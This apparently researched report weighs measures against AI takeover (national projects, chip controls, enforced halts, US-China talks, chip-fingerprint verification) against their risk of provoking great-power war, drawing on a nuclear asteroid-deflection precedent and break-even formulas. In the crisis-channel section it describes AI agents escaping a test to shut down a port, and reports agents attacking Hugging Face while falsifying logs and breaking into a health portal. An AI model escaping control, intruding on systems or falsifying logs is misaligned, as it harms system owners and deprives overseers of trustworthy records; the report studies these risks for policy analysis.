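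The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei first asked for. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

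It is also hard to tell how much has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when to resume. The company released new products in September and November, although it has held back some newer models. A six-week pause would add at most about 0.0015 points to the risk of an extinction-level war, so even a tiny safety benefit would justify it. But if a competitor reaches superintelligence first, Anthropic's pause may not delay superintelligence at all.

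Some researchers want a far longer slowdown. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk of AI takeover very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This would again risk provoking a war.

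## Talks, verification and crisis channels between the United States and China

A long slowdown would be much less likely to provoke a war if the United States and China agreed on it and could check each other's compliance. Neither would have to hold the other back or fear a sudden loss of power. Such an agreement could be "risk-superior" in Wiener's sense, because it would make both takeover and war less likely. The two governments are far from reaching one, but in September 2026 they announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

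### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi decided in May to restart official talks on AI after a lapse of more than two years, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. They announced the details after Xi's visit to Washington in September. The two governments' statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both describe a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. But the American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

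The leaders differed more in their own remarks. Xi said competition should be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle", and that AI must stay under human control. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

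Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that Trump and Xi's next meeting would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US tightened its chip controls. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

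The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He is the only source for this, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither that article nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions a separate session of the dialogue or a working channel, so the exchange due by November may have been only the presidents' own conversation. They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

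American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration, mainly because of how the American side had staffed it.

### What a crisis channel can do

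Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test and shut down a Chinese port. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers, and the army suspects that the United States is starting a war. With a crisis channel, the US government could tell China that the attack was an accident, explain what the agents were doing and help stop them. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation.

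In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites both cases. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

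A message sent through the channel is useful only if the sender knows what happened and the other side believes the message. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended. A week might be too long in a crisis. A government that had attacked on purpose would also claim that it was an accident, so the message would need evidence such as logs, which a government might not want to share with a rival.

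The Moscow-Washington hotline is the best historical test of a crisis channel. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach American leaders in translation. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the following summer, and first used it in a crisis during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate, not to join the war. Two days later, the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop advancing into Syria.

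Historians generally think the hotline helped in 1967 but was not the main reason the superpowers stayed out of the war. Neither superpower wanted to fight. Even with the hotline, the United States put its forces on higher nuclear alert during the next Arab-Israeli war, in 1973. Leaders could use the hotline to correct misunderstandings but not to solve the commitment problem.

A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials seem to have treated the 2024 AI talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the Americans saw them more narrowly, as a way to manage security risks. If China still ties AI talks to the wider relationship,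 it might close the AI channel in a crisis to show its anger, just when both sides needed it. Weekly talks between technical staff might be harder to cut off than talks between ministers.

So the channel could make an accidental war less likely, with very little downside. It would do much less to reduce the risk of takeover, although early warning of escaped agents could help both countries contain them. Bessent has also suggested the wider dialogue might cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

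### How verification could let both sides slow down

Limits on AI training would reduce takeover risk more directly, by giving developers more time for safety work. They would also keep any shift in power small, as in the bargaining example where the weaker side has no reason to attack. But each government would comply only if it thought the other was complying too.

Katzke and Futerman's example, in which each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, can show how reliable verification has to be. Suppose one state secretly races while its rival holds back. If inspectors catch it early, the rival starts racing too and each gets 1 point. If they don't, only the cheating state gets superintelligence. The table shows how likely early detection must be to make cheating a worse choice than holding back.

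| Value of having superintelligence alone | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points (Katzke and Futerman's figure) | None |
| 12 points | 18% |
| 20 points | 53% |
| 50 points | 82% |
| 100 points | 91% |

Verification doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be much better if governments think superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify what AI chips have been used to train. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, too short to reveal anything about the model, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The developer would then repeat parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted, to show that the recorded run produced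 those fingerprints. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. A random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10,000.

The main unsolved technical problem is how to keep the chips' records accurate when the chips belong to the government under inspection. Its engineers could take them apart and spend years learning how to forge or erase a fingerprint. Shavit's scheme works only if manufacturers can design chips that resist this. China is also trying to replace American chips with its own, so each country would have to trust records from chips the other had made. And because the method detects only training, a lab could run thousands of copies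 of a permitted model to do AI research without the fingerprints revealing it. The AI inspectors that Cotton-Barratt suggests might help here, if both sides could trust them.

Nuclear inspections worked under easier conditions. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and watched the gates of a missile factory. The treaty probably made nuclear war somewhat less likely, because some of these missiles could reach their targets within minutes, which left leaders almost no time to check a warning. But most historians credit the reduced danger more to Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy, which also made the treaty possible.

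This is only modest encouragement for AI limits. Unlike missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, though a limit on chips or computing power would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities. The treaty also came after the two governments had begun to trust each other more, whereas AI limits would have to work between governments still competing hard. But the hotline and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests both followed within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, so a bad enough scare can also produce agreements.

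### False reassurance, leaks and accusations

Agreements such as the promise to keep humans involved in major military operations can make leaders feel safer than they are. An officer with two minutes to approve a machine's plan is involved, but may have no real chance to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The danger of a false sense of security seems small for now, because neither government appears to have relaxed any precaution as a result of the talks. It would grow if officials began to present the dialogue as a substitute for regulating their countries' companies.

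Talks could also leak information that speeds up a rival. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid can also be used to train a model to do so, and an incident report may reveal a security flaw that other systems share. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A leak that helped China catch up would make the race closer, which could raise takeover risk but also make preventive war less likely. Fingerprints that reveal nothing about a model would avoid most of this problem, but exchanges between testing experts would not.

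Accusations of cheating helped end the 1987 treaty. The United States said in 2014 that Russia had tested a forbidden missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The dispute worsened relations but lasted for years without leading to war between the two countries. An accusation about AI could be more urgent if the accuser believed its rival was months from superintelligence. The understanding reached in Shenzhen sets no limits on training, so the only promise either side could break is the one about human control. Nobody can verify that promise from outside, since an attack may look the same whether a person or a machine launched it.

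### Could talks persuade both governments that AI is decisive?

When American experts explain to Chinese officials why advanced AI is dangerous, they also reveal how powerful they expect it to be. If the talks convinced both governments that AI would decide which of them dominated the other, they might race harder and become more willing to fight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify this belief as one of the main assumptions behind the case for racing, and point out that losing the race would be far less frightening without that assumption.

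American leaders were already describing AI as a race with China before the talks. In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At a press conference after the Shenzhen talks, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but also repeated his line that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). So the talks have probably not changed many minds in Washington. They could have more effect in Beijing, which shows fewer signs of racing, though there is no evidence of this in Xi's public remarks so far.

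In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation harder, encourages developers to cut corners, and may persuade other countries to start racing. The paper does not measure any effect on policy. There is better evidence that companies use this language to influence policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed some proposed regulations, including ones on copyright, by saying that such rules would hurt America's chances against China. But this does not show that governments would have regulated more without talk of a race.

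The "missile gap" shows how long such a belief can affect policy. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although pressure from Congress and the air force also influenced the number.

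Talking about danger may have a different effect from talking about winning. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in a survey experiment for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Americans who read about the risks of an AI arms race with China agreed more strongly with cooperating to avoid one than with investing more in military AI. The result suggests that talks about accidents and loss of control need not intensify a race, especially if negotiators present superintelligence as a danger to its owner too. Generals and ministers might react differently from the public, however.

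Presenting superintelligence as a prize would also make verification harder. In the table, a government that raised the value it placed on superintelligence from 12 points to 50 would need an 82% chance of detecting cheating, up from 18%. It might then reject inspections that it would have accepted before the talks began.

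## A precedent: nuclear explosives for asteroid defence

Researchers have studied a similar trade-off in planetary defence, the effort to stop asteroids and comets from hitting Earth, for over thirty years. A large asteroid could destroy civilisation, and a nuclear explosion might be the only way to stop it. But keeping nuclear explosives ready for that purpose could make nuclear war more likely.

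In the usual design, the device explodes near the asteroid. X-rays vaporise a thin layer of the surface, and the escaping vapour pushes the rest of the asteroid the other way. *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* (Baum, 2015) cites a 2007 NASA study that found this 10 to 100 times more effective than non-nuclear methods. The best-tested alternative is to crash a spacecraft into the asteroid, which NASA did in 2022, changing the orbit of a small asteroid called Dimorphos. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) reports that researchers widely regard nuclear explosives as the only current option for asteroids wider than 2 kilometres or discovered late.

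### The asteroid deflection dilemma

In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect a harmless one towards it. They thought redirecting one towards Earth would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

They then estimated that opportunities to steer an asteroid into Earth would be far more common than natural impacts. By their estimate, an asteroid at least 1.5 kilometres wide, which could kill more than a billion people, hits Earth about once every 500,000 years. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre wide that cross Earth's orbit, and about one a century would pass close enough for someone to steer it into Earth. Diverting one candidate, 1991 OA, in 2070 would take only about 60 megatons of nuclear explosives. Once astronomers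 had found all such asteroids, probably about 2,000, there would be about 20 opportunities a century, or one every five years.

By these figures, opportunities to cause an impact would be about 100,000 times as frequent as natural catastrophes, so people would cause as many catastrophic impacts as nature does if they exploited one opportunity in 100,000. Sagan and Ostro did not estimate the chance of misuse, but thought it was probably much higher than the natural risk. They pointed out that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own means of survival in 1945, so the threat of retaliation might not have stopped him.

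Sagan called this the "asteroid deflection dilemma" and illustrated it with a story retold in Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over*. The people of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily, drained a marsh to improve public health. The marsh had also protected the city from its enemies, who then wiped out the inhabitants.

Sagan and Ostro proposed looking for asteroids first and developing a way to deflect them only if one turned out to be dangerous. A telescope survey would cost about $300 million and find over 95% of the large asteroids within 30 years. It would probably give decades of warning, so waiting would have almost no downside. Comets from the outer solar system might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought that defending against them was beyond the world's means and would create even less acceptable risks.

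### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

Later writers have mostly rejected the idea that asteroids would make attractive weapons. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation would also harm the attacker. It would take months or years to arrive, and other countries would probably see it coming and could use the same technology to push it away. Defence would be easier than attack, because the attacker has to hit a small target and almost any change of course would make the asteroid miss. 80,000 Hours had suggested that deliberately deflecting an asteroid towards Earth could be the greatest threat from space this century, but revised its page in response to this argument.

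These points show that misuse is unlikely, but not that it is less likely than a natural catastrophe, which has only about a 1 in 500,000 chance in any year. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord judges a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. Founders Pledge concedes that armed forces sometimes develop weapons of doubtful military value, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

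A better reply is that people who wanted to destroy civilisation would have cheaper ways to try, such as a contagious biological weapon. If they would otherwise use one of those, asteroid deflection adds little to the total danger. Founders Pledge thinks this could change if people settle other planets, since a colony on Mars could bombard Earth with asteroids without harming itself.

### Baum's analysis

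In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (2019), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), asked whether a nuclear deflection programme would reduce the risk of an impact by more than it increased the risk of nuclear war and other violent conflict. This danger does not depend on anyone misusing an asteroid.

To assess the benefits, Baum asks what nuclear explosives would add if governments also used other methods. They might be necessary only for the largest asteroids and those closest to hitting Earth. Such impacts are rare but extremely destructive.

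As for the risks, GCRI's summary of the paper describes possible effects on nuclear disarmament and on the violent use of nuclear weapons. Disarmament could suffer because an explosive kept for asteroids is physically the same as a weapon, and other governments that doubted its purpose might keep weapons of their own. Some evidence suggests that planetary defence can influence decisions about arsenals. Scientific American described NASA's 2007 report as a counterargument to calls for abolishing nuclear weapons. A 2014 US government audit found that the agency responsible for the American stockpile was keeping some nuclear components for possible use against asteroids.

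Scientists can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often asteroids hit Earth, but they have no comparable data on how a deflection programme affects the chance of war. In his 2015 article, Baum estimated that an impact large enough to threaten civilisation happens about once every 100,000 years, and thought it reasonable to assume a nuclear war once every 100 to 1,000 years. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a model based on past nuclear close calls, likewise puts this risk at 0.1% to 1% a year for civilisations that keep nuclear weapons on high alert.

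Baum thought a large asteroid impact and a nuclear war would have similar consequences, because both would start with enormous explosions and then cool the planet. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, we can calculate how much a deflection programme could increase the yearly chance of nuclear war before it did more harm than good.

| Share of these impacts that only nuclear explosives would prevent | Tolerable increase if war happens once in 100 years | Tolerable increase if war happens once in 1,000 years |
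|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 1% |
| One in ten | 0.01% | 0.1% |

These are proportional increases, so in the top left cell the chance of war could rise only from 1% to 1.001% a year. Nobody can measure such a small effect. It is also easy to see why Baum opposed keeping a stockpile for asteroids if that would halt disarmament.

The severity of each catastrophe is uncertain too. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, argues that nobody knows how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe, and that there may be no clear threshold. By Sagan and Ostro's figures, asteroids 200 metres wide hit Earth about every 10,000 years, and those 2.5 kilometres wide about every million years. The estimated rate of catastrophic impacts could therefore vary a hundredfold depending on which sizes count as catastrophic.

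Nuclear weapons make a major war deadlier, but they may also deter governments from starting one. If keeping them halves the chance of a major war but makes such a war three times as deadly, expected deaths rise by half, whereas if it makes the war only one and a half times as deadly, expected deaths fall by a quarter. So even if planetary defence did slow disarmament, we could not be sure that it increased the danger. Scouras makes the more general point in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that we often do not know whether measures such as cutting arsenals do more good than harm.

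In his 2019 paper, Baum judges, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase total risk. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The benefit is small enough that even a slight increase in the risk of war would cancel it, but it is unclear whether nuclear deflection would raise or lower that risk.

### Treaties, false alarms and newer methods

Baum returned to the subject in a 2021 paper. In GCRI's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, his summary of that paper, he says that conflict between asteroid defence and nuclear disarmament would become a concern only in future decades, if the world had far fewer nuclear weapons. One proposal he had discussed in 2015 was for 10 to 20 devices, which would add little to arsenals of thousands. In 2021 he also considered whether using nuclear explosives in space would weaken the taboo against using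 them in war. He proposed a way for decision-makers to weigh this and possible treaty violations alongside the risks of asteroid impact and nuclear attack.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. Lawyers advising the UN-endorsed Space Mission Planning Advisory Group consider nuclear devices for planetary defence to be weapons. Kendal and her co-authors think the test ban might allow an explosion far from Earth, but worry that a government could disguise a weapons programme as asteroid defence. Engineers may never get to test the method on a real asteroid. Palmer (2025) adds that a failed launch could scatter radioactive material into the atmosphere.

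Research continues in the United States and China. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a one-megaton explosion 10 metres from an asteroid 160 metres wide. According to The Brighter Side of News' *A 1-megaton nuclear blast could prevent 97% of a city-killer asteroid*, about 97% of the material moved fast enough to escape the asteroid's gravity, but the simulation covered only a fraction of a second. A team at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology studied explosions inside a crater, which would transfer more energy to the asteroid. In the quickest version, the device would have to survive a high-speed crash before exploding, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Deep-crater nuclear blasts could defend Earth against asteroids*. A rival might suspect that such a device was also meant to destroy underground bunkers.

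Non-nuclear methods may reduce the need for nuclear explosives. Philip Lubin, one of Kendal's co-authors, has proposed breaking up asteroids with fast projectiles so that the fragments burn up in the atmosphere. Kendal and colleagues think such techniques could handle asteroids up to about a kilometre wide, depending on speed, density and warning time. Surveys have also found no asteroid larger than that on course to hit Earth in the next century. Both developments reduce the benefit of a nuclear programme, so an even smaller increase in the risk of war would cancel that benefit.

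Using telescopes to spot incoming asteroids, with a system for warning armed forces about them, reduces both dangers and so is a "risk-superior" measure in Wiener's sense. Without warning, a government might mistake an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere for a nuclear attack and launch its own missiles in response. GCRI counts 15 past false alarms about nuclear attack, none of which involved a real explosion. In 2018 an asteroid released 173 kilotons of energy over the Bering Sea, and the US military assessed it as a possible nuclear event.

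### What carries over to AI

In both cases, the side effects depend on how other governments interpret a protective measure. A nuclear device for stopping asteroids looks like a weapon, just as a guarded AI project meant to prevent takeover looks like a bid for military dominance. Baum suggested reassuring governments by dividing the devices, launchers and launch codes among the members of the UN Security Council, so that nobody could use them unless every member agreed. Countries could likewise share control of an AI project.

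Governments would find it harder to agree about AI than about asteroids. Any country with good telescopes can check an asteroid's path, and almost nobody would benefit from an impact. Governments do not agree that advanced AI would escape human control, and they expect great benefits from building it. They can disagree even about an asteroid. When astronomers briefly thought that asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit Earth in 2032, the possible impact sites included India. A failed attempt to deflect such an asteroid could move the impact from one country to another, and no international body has a clear mandate to decide whether to try.

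Baum's treatment of alternatives applies to AI. He credits nuclear explosives only with preventing the asteroid impacts that other methods could not. Similarly, an analyst should credit chip controls or threats of sabotage only with the reduction in takeover risk that a less provocative measure could not achieve.

Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait applies only partly to AI. It depended on decades of warning, whereas MIRI thinks AI could improve itself too quickly for anyone to stop it. But governments can still begin with the equivalent of a telescope survey. They would learn more about the danger from AI incident reports and chip tracking, without threatening anyone.

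The deflection dilemma most resembles the worry about obedient AI, because methods that steer a system away from takeover can also help its owner direct it against an enemy. Asteroids make poor weapons because they are slow, work once and devastate everyone, but an army could use obedient AI quickly, repeatedly and for limited aims.

The two cases differ most in the size of the risk being reduced. Baum's rate of one civilisation-threatening impact every 100,000 years implies a chance of 1 in 1,000 per century. The estimates of a catastrophic loss of control over AI that Wiblin mentioned range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. At the low end, the AI case resembles Baum's, because a tiny increase in the risk of war would cancel the benefit, but at the high end, the uncertainty about war that kept Baum from a firm conclusion would matter much less.

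## Calculating the net effect on extinction risk

Baum compared asteroid impacts with nuclear war by asking how large an increase in one risk would cancel a reduction in the other. The same method works for AI takeover and great-power war. We can use it to calculate how much a measure against AI takeover would have to raise the chance of war before it did more harm than good, but not how much the measure would actually change that chance.

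### How the measures compare

| Measure | How it lowers takeover risk | How it could raise war risk | Could careful design remove the danger? | Main evidence on war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI project | Gives the leader time for safety work | A rival fears a sudden loss of power and attacks first | Partly, if the leader reassures its rival early | Bargaining theory, a war game, expert essays |
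| Chip export controls | Lengthen the lead, if the leader uses it for safety | China has less to lose in a war over Taiwan | Partly, by loosening them | A disputed historical analogy |
| Threats of sabotage | Deter or slow recursive self-improvement | Attacks and retaliation escalate | Only partly, because the threat has to be real | Theory, and attacks on weaker states' nuclear plants |
| Enforced halt | Stops training above a fixed limit | The coalition attacks an outsider, or one member accuses another of cheating | Largely, if every great power joins willingly | A draft treaty and its supporters' judgements |
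| Alignment research | Makes AI systems less likely to seize power | Armies trust AI to develop deadlier weapons | Partly, by training AI to refuse such work | Arguments about existing techniques |
| Slower development | Leaves more time for alignment | People wait longer for an AI that might prevent war | Not the wait itself, but a country can avoid imposing it on rivals | Models with guessed inputs |
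| Talks and verification | Make joint limits possible | Leaks, false reassurance and accusations | Mostly | Cold War hotlines and inspections |

Nobody has measured the effect of any of these on the chance of war. The evidence is best for talks, because rivals have used hotlines and inspections before, and it suggests that talks make war slightly less likely. Evidence on alignment research is the most speculative, because it concerns weapons that don't exist and whether armies would be willing to let AI build them.

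A danger should count less against a measure if governments can remove it. For example, the leader of a national project could let foreign inspectors in and still do its safety work. Threats of sabotage are harder to make safe, because they deter only if the rival believes an attack might come.

### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the chance of extinction through AI takeover, *w* the chance of great-power war, and *e* lethality given war. The chance that a war kills everyone is then *we*. If the two dangers are independent, so that a war makes takeover neither more nor less likely, the total risk of extinction is

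*R* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *we*)

Suppose a measure lowers *a* by *d* but raises *w* by *x*. Humanity's chance of surviving both dangers stays the same if

(1 − *a* + *d*)(1 − *we* − *xe*) = (1 − *a*)(1 − *we*)

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *d*(1 − *we*) / [*e*(1 − *a* + *d*)]

If *d* is small, we can drop it from the denominator to get *d*(1 − *we*) / [*e*(1 − *a*)]. The terms (1 − *we*) and (1 − *a*) also partly correct for overlap between the dangers. Preventing a takeover doesn't help if war kills everyone anyway, and an extra war does no further harm if the future is already lost to takeover. When both risks are small, these terms are close to 1 and the rule is roughly *x* = *d*/*e*.

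The table uses a 10% chance of extinction through takeover and a 10% chance of war. It shows how many percentage points the chance of war would have to rise to cancel the benefit of a measure.

| Lethality given war | If the measure cuts takeover risk by 1 point | If it cuts takeover risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Impossible (about 1,100) | Impossible (about 111) |
| 1% | Impossible (about 110) | 11 |
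| 5% | 22 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The chance of war can rise by at most 90 points, from 10% to 100%, so if lethality is below about 1.2%, no increase could cancel a one-point cut in takeover risk. The forecasts for this century put the chance of war well above 10%, but starting from a higher figure makes little difference. At 40%, the 11 points in the first column at 10% lethality would fall only to 10.5.

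The net effect depends far more on lethality, the probability that a great-power war would cause extinction. If lethality is 1%, the central guess from the surveys and forecasts, no increase in the chance of war could outweigh a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk, counting only extinction. If lethality is 50%, ten times the top of the plausible range, a two-point increase in the chance of war would cancel the benefit of that cut.

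The calculation should count only the risk reduction that a less provocative measure could not achieve. Suppose an enforced halt would cut takeover risk by one percentage point and a voluntary slowdown would cut it by 0.9 points. The halt's added benefit is then 0.1 points, which an 11-point rise in the chance of war would cancel at 1% lethality. An enforced halt could plausibly raise the chance of war that much if a great power refused to join.

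### More wars or deadlier wars

A measure can also make war deadlier without changing how likely it is, which is the main worry about alignment research. The net effect then depends heavily on the chance of war. To cancel a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk, lethality would have to rise from 1% to about 12% if the chance of war is 10%, but only to about 3.7% if it is 40%.

The measures most likely to start a war may therefore not be the ones most likely to cause extinction. Suppose a national project raises the chance of an early preventive war by 20 percentage points. The two sides would fight mostly with today's weapons, so suppose the war would have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. The project then adds about 0.02 points to the risk of extinction. Now suppose obedient AI never causes a war but raises the chance of extinction from a war that would happen anyway from 1% to 3%.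 With a 40% chance of war, this adds about 0.8 points, or 40 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone worried about extinction should pay as much attention to future arsenals as to the next crisis over Taiwan.

### If war makes takeover more likely

The formula treats war and takeover as independent, but a government at war might deploy AI that it would otherwise have tested for another year. Suppose a war has a 1% chance of killing everyone and, if people survive it, raises the chance of extinction through takeover by five percentage points. A measure that cuts takeover risk by one point, with or without a war, would leave the total risk of extinction unchanged if it raised the chance of war by about 17 points. If war and takeover were independent, the chance of war would have to rise by 110 points, which is impossible. If war added only one point to takeover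 risk, the break-even rise would be about 53 points.

So the indirect danger from a war could easily exceed the direct one. Even if great powers never fight, Clare thinks tension between them could hamper cooperation against other risks and speed up work on dangerous technology. But tension might also reduce risk, because countries would develop more defences and adopt more varied policies, which are less likely to fail together. He was so unsure of the overall effect of tension that he left it out of his numerical model.

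A war might make takeover less likely for a time. If fighting over Taiwan destroyed the factories that make most advanced AI chips, developers would have to train smaller models, and safety researchers might gain several years. If that cut takeover risk by five percentage points, a war with a 1% chance of causing extinction would reduce the total risk of extinction. Few people would welcome a war on those grounds, which is a good reason not to judge policies by extinction risk alone.

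Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* give a rough idea of the combined effect. He puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six. Clare notes that Ord attributes about a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war. With Clare's 35% chance of war by 2100, each war would carry about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, including through its effects on other dangers. A one-point cut in takeover risk would then offset a rise of about 22 points in the chance of war. Ord's and Clare's estimates cover slightly different periods, and both are guesses.

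### If people survive a takeover

The formula also assumes that *a* measures extinction and not just loss of control. Now let *a* be the chance of takeover, and let *s* be the share of takeovers that kill everyone. We can assume that AI systems in control of the world would not let human governments fight a war of extinction. The total risk of extinction is then *sa* + (1 − *a*)*we*, and the break-even rise in the chance of war becomes

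*x* = *d*(*s* − *we*) / [*e*(1 − *a* + *d*)]

If every takeover kills everyone, *s* is 1 and the formula is the same as the earlier one. The next table compares that case with Redwood's guess that *s* is 1/4, again using a 10% chance of takeover, a 10% chance of war and a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk.

| Lethality given war | Break-even rise if every takeover kills everyone | Break-even rise if a quarter do |
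|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | 27 points |
| 5% | 22 points | 5.4 points |
| 10% | 11 points | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.4 points |

Using Redwood's figure, a measure could add about a quarter as much risk of war before it increased the overall risk of extinction. At 1% lethality, a rise of 27 percentage points is still very large, though the most confrontational measures might cause one.

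Counting existential catastrophes instead of extinctions means using the middle column and widening *e* to include wars that leave survivors with no hope of recovery. Clare puts the chance of one such outcome, a permanent global dictatorship, at about 1 in 10,000 after a great-power war, based on a 1% chance that a totalitarian state takes over the world and a 1% chance that its rule is then secure enough to last forever. This is negligible compared with 1% lethality. A war fought with advanced AI might be worse, since *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* argues that AI-related global catastrophes are much harder to recover from than others.

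### Counting deaths instead of extinctions

A war that leaves billions of survivors adds nothing to extinction risk, yet it could be the worst event in history. Counting expected deaths includes such wars in the calculation. If a takeover would kill all 8 billion people, one percentage point of takeover risk equals 80 million expected deaths. An 8-percentage-point rise in the chance of a war that kills one billion people also adds 80 million.

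The table extends this to other wars. Clare puts the deaths in the Second World War at about 75 million. The last column uses Redwood's guess that a takeover would kill half of all people on average. (These figures ignore the small chance that takeover and war both happen.)

| Deaths in the war | Rise that cancels a 1-point cut if a takeover kills everyone | Rise that cancels it if a takeover kills half on average |
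|---|---|---|
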